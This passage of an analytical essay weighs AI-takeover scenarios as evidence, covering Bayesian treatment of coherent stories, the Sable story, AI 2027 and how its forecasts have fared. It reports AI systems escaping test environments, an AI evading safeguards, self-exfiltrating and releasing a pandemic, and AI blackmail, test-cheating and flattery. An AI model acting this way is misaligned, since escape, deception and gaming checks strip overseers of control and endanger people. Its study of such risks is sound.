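A simpler way to divide the question is to ask for forecasts under different conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2026 survey, which asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. Besides the 2100 forecasts described earlier, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. So people probably disagree about the overall risk partly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds.

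To combine the two sets of figures, a reader needs the probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the expert panel behind the survey, gives an average forecast that 23% of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had most closely resembled the rapid scenario. This figure is easy to mistake for the probability of rapid progress, but an expert who thinks rapid progress has only a 10% chance could still expect 23% of the panel to choose that scenario.

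Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time to adapt. They also expected serious harm short of a global catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute found more disagreement about whether harm would grow to the point of killing a tenth of humanity, since some forecasters expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules. Carlsmith and the superforecasters had disagreed about a similar question, whether people would contain the damage once it had begun.

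## What a coherent story is worth as evidence

A takeover story with a 0.1% chance of coming true can still give a reasonable reader grounds to think takeover more likely than they did before. How much more likely depends on how much harder it would have been for a capable author to write an equally good story if takeover were impossible. If it would have been just as easy, the story gives the reader no reason to change their estimate.

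### One path without an obvious gap

Some people doubt that AI could defeat humanity because they can't see how it would happen. A scientist at RAND, writing in Scientific American, described a research project on a doubt of this kind. The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. One good scenario would refute this, even if events were very unlikely to follow it. (A story in which AI systems take control and leave people alive would not, since the hypothesis is about extinction.)

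A story can count as such an example only after people who know the subject, such as biologists, engineers and security officials, have checked it for steps that wouldn't work. If they find none, the story shows that at least one path to takeover has no obvious gap, though it may still have one that nobody noticed.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, so it can quantify how much a coherent takeover story is worth as evidence. Let F be the claim that takeover is feasible, meaning that some path would work if AI systems took it. Let S be the discovery that someone can write a takeover story in which reviewers find no gap.

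P(F given S) = P(S given F) × P(F) / [P(S given F) × P(F) + P(S given not F) × P(not F)]

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% credence in F. They think there is a 90% chance that someone could write such a story if takeover is feasible, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because reviewers often miss flaws. After seeing the story, their credence should be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. The table varies the 60% and keeps the other two numbers fixed.

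| Chance of such a story if takeover is not feasible | Credence after seeing one | Credence if nobody can write one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 85% | 10.5% | 6.9% |

With lenient reviewers, as in the last row, the story barely changes the reader's credence. Approval from reviewers who want the story to fail is stronger evidence than approval from admirers, because they are less likely to let a story with a hidden gap through. In every row, failure would change the reader's credence by a larger factor than success does, because someone would very probably have succeeded if takeover were feasible. These credences are about whether takeover is feasible, not whether it will happen. In the middle row, someone who thinks a feasible takeover has an even chance of happening would raise their credence that it will happen from 5% to about 7%.

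A story can rationally change someone's mind even though it reports no new facts, because ordinary readers, unlike a perfect reasoner, don't already know which stories hold together. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a similar kind of ignorance in chess. The rules determine every possible game, but no player can see all the consequences, so a surprising move by a stronger player reveals something that was already true of chess. A good takeover story can likewise reveal something to a reader who knew all the relevant facts but had never put them together.

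On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two also suggest that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing than one. That holds only to the extent that the stories are separate tests. In the middle row of the table, one story multiplies the odds of feasibility by 1.5, so ten independent stories would raise the reader's probability from 10% to 86%. But reviewers who missed the gap in one story will probably miss similar gaps in the next nine, so the reader's estimate should end up far below 86%.

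### Which story the reader sees

An author can try many plots, drop the ones that don't work and publish the best. Suppose each draft has a 30% chance of surviving review if takeover is feasible and a 10% chance if it isn't, independently of the other drafts. If an author writes one draft and it survives, a reader who thought there was a 10% chance that takeover is feasible should raise that to 25%. If the author writes twenty drafts and publishes one that survives, the reader should raise it only to about 11%, because at least one of the twenty would survive 88% of the time even if takeover were not feasible. Readers would need to know how many drafts failed, and authors rarely mention it.

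Polishing has a similar effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027. In a 2025 interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he said his team chose the scenario's events as its best guess about the future. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging, and more than 100 people commented on a draft. Their comments may have removed mistakes, which would make the scenario better evidence, but the rewriting made it more pleasant to read without making its events more likely. Readers can't tell how much of the smoothness comes from the corrections and how much from the rewriting.

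The Sable story was also changed for a 40-minute video version. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the retelling*, most of the changes were meant either to simplify the plot or to bring Sable closer to current AI systems. These are sensible reasons to change a film script, and the changes probably make the story easier to believe, but they don't reflect new discoveries about AI.

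Which stories exist also depends on who is willing to write them. AI 2027 took about five people more than half a year of full-time work. When the team held a contest for other scenarios, it received about 15 entries, most of them very poor. People who expect AI to go well have less reason to spend half a year writing about it, so a shortage of good optimistic scenarios is weak evidence that none are possible.

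Some critics conclude that a narrative is not evidence, since anyone can write another with a different ending. They have a point if "evidence" means, as in evidence-based policy, results that other people have scrutinised and repeated. But the claim is too strong under Bayes' rule, where anything more likely under one hypothesis than under another is evidence, although it may be very weak.

The possibility of a rival ending also weakens forecasts more than claims about what is feasible. Equally convincing stories of takeover and of human control cancel out as forecasts. But both outcomes can be feasible, so each story can still support the claim that its own ending is feasible.

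Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, has written stories with both kinds of ending. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) until 2040. The team calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In an August 2026 episode of *Scaling Laws*, Lawfare's podcast on AI and law, Kokotajlo explained that the scenario assumes the government does what the team recommends. So readers can learn from both stories what might be possible, but not which ending is more likely.

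Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write a detailed story of their own. In their experience, optimistic stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align (to give the aims its makers intend) or unrealistically powerless. The invitation is fair, but the two sides disagree about what is realistic, so a third party would have to judge the stories.

### When coherence points to truth

Detectives become more confident when their evidence fits together. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, works out when they should. In its murder case, one source says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports supports the story if the sources are partly reliable and each reports only what it observed. The fit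 is worth little if the sources agreed on the story beforehand, or if one saw the jacket and the other two guessed the rest from that.

Their formula gives the probability that all n reported claims are true:

P(all true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here aᵢ is the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the claims are false. The ratio x is a source's chance of reporting a claim if it is false, divided by its chance of reporting the claim if it is true. If a source is never wrong, x is 0, and coherence adds nothing because the claims are already certain. When x is 1, the source is answering at random and any coherence is due to chance.

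Suppose an engineer reports that a company's AI system hides its aims during tests, a cloud provider reports that the system has copied itself onto rented computers, and a bank reports payments for those computers that nobody approved. Each source is five times as likely to make its report if the claim is true as if it is false, so x is 0.2. Before the reports, there was a 5% chance that all three claims were true. The claims tend to be true or false together, so there was a 5% chance that exactly one was false, a 10% chance that exactly two were, and an 80% chance that all three were. The formula then gives a 71% chance that all three are true. If the claims were less closely connected, and those last three chances were 30%, 45% and 20%, the result would be 39%. The sources and the initial 5% are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how well the claims fit together.

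Now suppose a novelist puts the same three claims into a story about next year. The novelist has observed none of these events and chose each one to fit the others. If they would have written the story whether or not it was going to come true, its probability stays at 5%. Even a gifted forecaster who was five times as likely to write it if it was going to come true as if it wasn't would raise the probability only to 21%. Because the claims come from one source instead of three, the fit between them can't add further support.

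It can affect the initial 5%, though. Three unrelated claims with a 20% chance each have a 0.8% chance of all being true. If instead the first makes the second 80% likely, and the two together make the third 80% likely, the chance is 12.8%. So a plot whose events really would cause one another is more probable than a random list of equally likely events. But readers have to judge the causal links from the text, and a skilled author can make a weak one look strong.

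Similar stories from several authors are stronger evidence than a story from one, but the authors are rarely independent. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that AI 2040 has six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on AI 2027. Even writers who have never met may have read the same papers. Madsen and colleagues study sources that are partly dependent on one another because they share a background. If ten scenarios all begin with a company automating its own research, their strength as evidence depends on how many of the writers reached that idea separately.

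Readers also cannot simply believe the most coherent story, because which of two sets of claims gains more from fitting together can depend on how reliable the sources are. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann argue that no ranking by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set deserves more belief, even when everything else is equal.

Their work does partly excuse people who trust a detailed account more than a simple one. *Unreliable sources and the conjunction fallacy* applies it to claims that come from different sources. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI system hid its aims and copied itself. A careful investigator then reports that it did, and is ten times as likely to report this if it is true than if it is false. The report raises the chance to 34%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that another company's system hid its aims,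 and an anonymous rumour says it did. If the rumour is twice as likely to circulate when it is true, it raises the chance to 18%. The detailed claim is now more credible than the simple one. This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the investigator's report also raises the chance that the first system hid its aims to at least 34%. Hartmann and Meijs (2010), in *Walter the Banker*, also construct a case in which they consider it rational to rate the longer claim higher.

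This reasoning works for witnesses because their details can show that they were there. Nobody has witnessed the future events in a takeover story, so its details can at most show that its author has thought hard. The reasoning also may not describe how people actually think. *Unreliable sources and the conjunction fallacy* reports an experiment in which an older psychological model fitted people's answers better than Bovens and Hartmann's model did.

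### Sable and the predictable ending

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, summarises the book's story of an AI called Sable. Sable gets around its safety restrictions, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space.

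Kraus finds parts of this story implausible. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI laws. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. Events have since partly tested these objections. In July 2026, according to the host of *Scaling Laws*, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. People noticed, as Kraus would expect, but the containment had still failed.

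Yudkowsky and Soares can accept such criticisms because their confidence is in the ending. Someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves without being at least as good as Stockfish, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky made the same argument in an older essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, about a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, and doesn't need to know where the drive starts, but he can predict that they will arrive.

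The essay also says the passenger has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city. The matching claims about AI are that a system will have aims whose pursuit takes control away from humans, will be able to outplan everyone who resists, and will understand the world well enough to do so. If these claims are true, proving that Sable's virus wouldn't work is little comfort, because Sable would do something else.

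But chess players and airport passengers have good evidence for their premises. Stockfish's aim is part of its program, and it has won a huge number of games. The passenger knows the driver. Critics dispute every premise about future AI systems, starting with their aims. Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI systems that blackmailed people, cheated at programming tasks or flattered their users as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human failings. They also reject the book's comparison of training with evolution, which produced humans who love ice cream. Evolution could shape brains only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI system directly, so they expect its results to be more predictable.

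Kraus questions whether a hostile system would win, since intelligence is not the same as power. By the time a superintelligence exists, billions of other capable AI agents could help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side. The chess comparison doesn't show who would win, because chess players start with the same pieces. Even a modest player can beat a very strong one who starts without a queen or rooks, and humanity begins with the armies, factories and power stations. We don't know how large an advantage in intelligence would make up for that.

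They also disagree about whether people would have time to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that safety methods must work the first time an AI system is strong enough to defeat humanity, and that tests on weaker systems can't show whether they will. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody could easily switch off Microsoft, but it can't take over the world either. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can find and fix problems.

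Suppose a reader thinks takeover is 95% likely if an AI system has harmful aims, has the ability to defeat humanity, and no one corrects it in time. They give the aims a 50% chance, the ability 50% given the aims, and the lack of correction 60% given both. Their probability of takeover by this route is about 14%. The chess argument supports only the 95%. It also makes the debate more manageable, because people can look for evidence about three premises more easily than about hundreds of plot details. But the Sable story can't provide that evidence, because it assumes all three premises.

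The story can show which other assumptions the argument doesn't depend on. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares kept Sable, the AI in their story, from improving itself much until humans had already lost, to show that the danger doesn't depend on an AI rapidly making itself smarter. One plausible story is enough for this purpose, however unlikely it is.

### Testing a plan with a story

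The AI Futures Project uses stories to find faults in policies. Its essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* introduced the method in October 2025. The writer describes a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether anyone involved has a reason to act differently. The essay gives examples of proposals that have problems when tested this way.

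| Proposal | Problem that appears when someone writes the story |
|---|---|
| Many nations develop human-level AI together, democratically | It sounds good, but its supporters may have no idea what it means in practice |
| Governments retrain workers who lose their jobs | AI may soon do the new jobs too |
| The United States beats China to human-level AI | Nobody has decided what the winner does next |
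| Countries sign an AI safety agreement | Each country has reasons to look for a way out |
| The United States and China pause before AI outperforms human programmers | Much of the technology for checking compliance doesn't exist yet |
| The law makes AI companies liable for harm | A company may still use an AI system it doesn't trust, for fear of losing the race |

The pause was the team's own proposal. After noticing the problem, they added an emergency programme to develop the missing technology earlier in the story, and changed their real policy priorities to match.

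A scenario in which a policy solves the hard problems doesn't have to be likely. If nobody can write even one, the policy is probably bad, but writing one shows only that the policy meets a minimum standard. Likelihood still matters for smaller policies, and the essay advises their supporters to ask how much they had to change their usual expectations of the future for the policy to make a difference.

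Writing a story can also turn up possibilities that its authors had overlooked. Kokotajlo's team played war games while preparing AI 2027, and in one, advanced AI systems invented a reliable lie detector. Leaders could then test each other every day for treaty violations, which made a treaty much easier to agree on. The president also used it to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The game gave the team a new question to investigate, though it was not evidence that any of this will happen.

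The essay acknowledges that authors may become more confident just because they have written something concrete, and may overrate the one future they have imagined in detail. It recommends writing several scenarios and preferring policies that work in many of them. This is close to scenario planning, which *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes as judging strategies across several plausible futures. CFG's *The future of AI*, for example, offers policymakers five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's essay objected that asking whether everyone is following their incentives assumes that leaders do so, when some act out of pride or on a whim.

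AI 2040 was the method's first large trial. Kokotajlo's team had to consider what would happen if the deal between the United States and China collapsed after years of building data centres. Kokotajlo guesses that a hundred times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times as fast, so the race that followed could be faster than the one the deal had prevented. The plan therefore includes a way to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. But the team missed another weakness. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the two countries reach their deal. Less than a month after publishing the scenario, which had taken his team most of a year, Kokotajlo said he thought serious American regulation would realistically come first and would make the deal more likely.

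## AI 2027: what it claimed, what critics said and how it has fared

AI 2027 is a good test case because it gives dates and numbers for an AI takeover, and part of the story can already be checked. Published on 3 April 2025, it follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company with a Chinese rival close behind. OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its research during 2026, automate coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The story has two endings, and its authors thought the darker one more likely. In that ending, the systems have their own goals, end up running the world, and kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

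### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues expect the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade to exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Their scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), "represents our best guess about what that might look like", they write. They say they are aiming for predictive accuracy and are not recommending anything. They also call the task impossible, and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

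The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on readers' comments. Scott Alexander rewrote the story, and his co-authors credit him with "the fun parts".

In each exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the arrival of human-level AI. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that play begins in April 2027 in the story because that is the last point that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, governments may do extreme things, and the games diverge. Sometimes the AI does what people intended, sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war. The authors had therefore seen many versions of the later plot before they published one.

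Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that he and his colleagues wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. On the big questions, such as when AI would take off and whether it would be misaligned, they chose what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details they knew to be improbable. For example, they gave the AI one specific set of goals, which Lifland recalls thinking was perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

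The killing of humanity is another such choice. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and says that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thinks such an AI would have to give up very little to keep humans alive. A reader who remembers AI 2027 mainly as a prediction of extinction is remembering an outcome that its authors considered about as likely as not, even after a takeover.

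### Why 2027: mode and median

The title has caused more confusion than anything in the plot. A forecaster's mode is the single year they think most likely, while their median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. These differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as in this invented forecast for AGI:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
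|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| Later or never | 37% | |

This forecaster's mode for the arrival of AGI is 2027 and the median is 2029. The forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still give a 70% chance that AGI will not exist by the end of that year.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, had median forecasts for AGI of 2028 and 2031 respectively, so they disagreed with sceptics about 2027 less than it seemed. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing very frightening would have happened, AI would not have automated AI research, and Chinese spies would not have stolen an AI system. One of the scenario's co-authors commented under it, agreeing with most of the list "in the median case". AI 2027 had been roughly this co-author's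 80th percentile for speed, meaning they saw about a 20% chance of faster progress.

AI 2027 took its year from Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing in early 2024. His median had moved later by the time of publication, but Lifland told AXRP that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. The figures for computing power were easy to change because little else depended on them. Detailed stories therefore have the practical disadvantage of being harder to revise than a single number.

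On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the top of the scenario saying that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The confusion continued in January 2026, when several newspapers reported that the team had postponed its forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says the newspapers compared an old mode (the most likely year) with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the delay would have looked like three and a half years if measured from the year in the title. The team accepts some of the blame because it had not displayed its medians prominently.

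Readers also can't work out how fast someone expects events to unfold by comparing two median dates. Lifland's median was 2032 for an AI that can replace a company's programmers and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. When forecasts have long tails, the time between two median dates can differ from the median time between the events.

### What the critics said

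Gary Marcus, whose calculation based on eight unlikely steps appears earlier, also objected to how AI 2027 persuades readers. He had read part of a draft and thought it had the flourishes of a thriller, such as a troubled president who wonders whether the AI systems are really on his side. According to Marcus, the story turns to politics where it should explain how OpenBrain built its next system. For instance, readers learn about Agent-3 through a briefing for the president. He also thought the scenario should have accounted for the industry's many broken promises, such as driverless cars for everyone by 2017.

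This is a fair criticism of the main text, where a vivid scene can easily hide a missing cause. The technical reasoning is in appendices, and Marcus thought one of them made a decent argument that superhuman coding could arrive by 2027. His complaint about missing probabilities is also partly right. AI 2027 has a supplement comparing possible goals for the AI, but the story presents one set of goals as fact.

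The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code behind the date. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extends a trend that METR measured in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a human would need. In one version of the curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a limited time:

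4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in less than four years wherever it starts, even if current systems could only handle tasks that take a person a nanosecond. A forecast should depend on what AI can do now, and after a few years this one hardly does. Reaching infinity isn't absurd, because an AI that could do tasks of any length would have no finite limit to measure.

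Lifland agreed with some of titotal's points and changed the model, though he thought the critique was too dismissive of such forecasting in general. In July 2025 he moved his median estimate for the arrival of AGI from 2031 to 2033. He attributes the change to corrections to the model and to a METR trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

Lunt objected that the 193 pages of research supporting AI 2027 make guesses look like calculations. The research estimates how long it would take to get from superhuman coding to superhuman AI research by listing four possibilities and giving each a probability (15%, 25%, 30% and 30%) and a guessed number of years. Lunt suspected that people who know very little about four options give each something near 25%. Precise figures can make a forecast seem better founded than it is, as names and months can in a story. Lunt also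 made predictions, and admitted that they were guesses too. The figures in AI 2027 at least let a critic find the particular guess that matters and dispute it.

In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questioned the story's ending rather than its dates. He noted that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. Yet medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and a world that can do that should also be much harder to infect. Buterin guessed that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by 3 and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together that is a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles. An engineered virus might still kill a great many people, but an AI that expected its attack to partly fail would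 have a reason not to try.

Buterin's defence works only if local authorities run it independently of the leading AI, that AI cannot hack all of them at once, and it has not convinced people that they need no defence. In AI 2027, the first condition fails well before the attack, because governments have handed almost everything over to AI systems by 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the outcome is overdetermined by then and that the virus is only the mechanism AI 2027 happens to use. Better air filters would then affect how humans lose more than whether they lose. Buterin's argument is stronger for the earlier years, when it is still unclear whether one system will get far ahead of all the others. Many takeover stories assume that one will, and that assumption is a better target for criticism than the virus.

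Other readers find the story too orderly. A commenter on an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts said the story badly underestimates civil unrest, since in the happier ending people accept losing their jobs because they receive welfare. MIRI also thought the plot ran too smoothly. Lifland partly agrees. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. The chance of at least one in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 is 63%, but an author who always writes the most likely version of the next month will never include one. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more such events, but each would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

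Ordinary delays have the same effect. If a project has ten steps and each has a 20% chance of a six-month delay, each step will most likely be on time, but the most likely number of delays over the whole project is two, which add a year. AI 2027 took its overall date from Kokotajlo's forecast and did not add up steps, so this is a bigger problem for its plot than for the year in its title.

### The 2021 scenario

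People took AI 2027 seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which covered 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with correctly predicting AI systems that write out their reasoning step by step, the use of more computing power for each answer, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that someone who overlooked the 2021 scenario's date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed.

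The authors concede that it also got many things wrong. Kokotajlo has said, for example, that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The successes are impressive for 2021, but his own team selected them, and calculating a success rate would also require counting the failures. Three of the four successes are about technology, while the failure he named is about how people would respond to it.

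### How the predictions have turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Six months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% and also assessed the story's predictions for 2026. The table combines results from both.

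| What the authors predicted | What they found |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| AI agents impress people but are unreliable, and many companies use them anyway | Broadly right |
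| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| The best Chinese systems are about six months behind | About four months behind on one index |

An earlier outside check was more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, about a month late. But the predictions covered only five months, so taking six means that progress ran at about 83% of the predicted pace. These were also the easiest predictions to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one of them, about how companies train AI systems to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

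The overall percentage depends on how the graders average. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in the February grading were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75%. The authors prefer to average by category so that computing power has less weight, which gives the figure of about 65%. A graph the team had shared also contained an error. On one measure of coding ability, progress was at 66% of the pace of the line in that graph, but 104% of the pace of a more typical run of the model behind it.

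The authors graded AI's contribution to AI research at 17%. Second Thoughts first took this to mean that AI was helping only 17% as much as predicted, but the authors replied that the grade was low because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose, in invented units, that they had predicted a rise from 10 to 22, later decided that the true starting level was 2, and now measure 12. The contribution has risen by 10 units, or 83% of the predicted 12-unit rise. Measured from the original starting point of 10, it has risen by only 2 units, or 17% of the predicted rise.

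AI 2027's worst miss in the August regrading was its prediction that AI would become far more prominent in people's minds. The survey its authors had chosen to measure this showed no change. They suspect the survey was a poor measure, since AI does seem to be a bigger topic than a year earlier. They may be right, but an author who can change the measure after seeing the result can make almost any prediction look correct.

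The authors convert the pace into dates by stretching the timeline for the rest of the story. AI 2027 places the leap from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the leap would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, about 32 to 51 months after publication. This assumes that the rest of the story is right apart from its speed, which early predictions about revenue and test scores can't establish.

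### Forecasts that moved later and then earlier

For most of 2025, the authors' forecasts moved away from the year in their title.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The team's forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when a company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI to write code had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the team moved its dates slightly earlier again.

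The largest shift came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7.) This put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an acceleration by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

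The update says that all its authors now expect an AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive, probably in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028.

Real progress could be five months ahead of the story on this measure and still be behind on others. At the 75% pace that the team used in August, it would have been nearly five months behind by November. The 75% figure averages many measures, while the five-month lead concerns a single effect at a single company. AI's contribution to research was one of the slowest measures in both earlier gradings, so either it sped up dramatically within months or the earlier estimates were too low. METR's estimate is also rough, since METR would not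 have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. By the same reasoning, that range means an AI-driven factor of about 1.2 to 2.4.

A single surprise with a 4% chance doesn't prove the model wrong. The authors still looked for a fault in it, but reached no firm conclusion. For one of their new estimates, they kept only the same model's simulated futures that match METR's figure. This gives February 2027 as the median date for the automated researcher, but it relies on a small fraction of the futures from a model that had just failed to predict that figure. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't have this weakness, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

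Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks the authors moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks the authors should have updated months earlier, when the companies were reporting faster progress. He points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in the rate can move the date a lot. That would explain how competent forecasters could go from 2027 to 2030 and most of the way back in under two years. It is also a reason not to treat the delay in 2025 as refuting the scenario or the November update as vindicating it.

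### Trends, plot and ending

As of December 2026, the authors have graded only predictions from the part of AI 2027 in which they had most confidence. That part runs to April 2027, the last point they considered close to a robust prediction. So far they have predicted the trends well. AI systems got better at coding, earned a great deal of money and began to speed up AI research. By spring 2026, revenue was ahead of the scenario's forecast. Marcus had expected the authors to be wrong about timing by years, if not decades, but so far they have been off by months. Lunt's prediction that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027 already looks hard to defend.

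AI 2027 was less accurate about the particular arrangement of companies and governments. No single company has a long lead, and China has not merged its AI projects. It is unsurprising that the scenario's trends have held up better than its plot events, since a trend can continue whatever an individual president or company does, while a plot event needs certain people to make certain choices. Judging the scenario by whether its scenes have occurred therefore underrates it as a forecast of AI progress. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the accurate revenue figures that the spies and the secret memo will follow.

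A commenter on Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories. In the first, AI improves steadily until early 2027, and in the second it suddenly takes over most office work. The first could come true without the second, because much of what people do at work is harder to automate than a test question. Lifland expects some evidence about this leap to appear before it happens, but warns that it will need careful interpretation. METR's estimate is evidence of this kind, because AI 2027 relies on an AI-driven speed-up of research to produce the leap.

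It is much weaker evidence about takeover. The forecaster in the opening section gave takeover a 30% chance if a company automates its research by 2030 and a 10% chance if none does, or 20% overall. If the news from November raises this person's estimate of the chance of automation by 2030 to 90%, the overall figure rises to 28%, and even certainty would raise it only to 30%. To go higher, the forecaster would have to raise the 30% estimate itself, perhaps because automation in 2027 would leave less time to prepare than automation in 2029.

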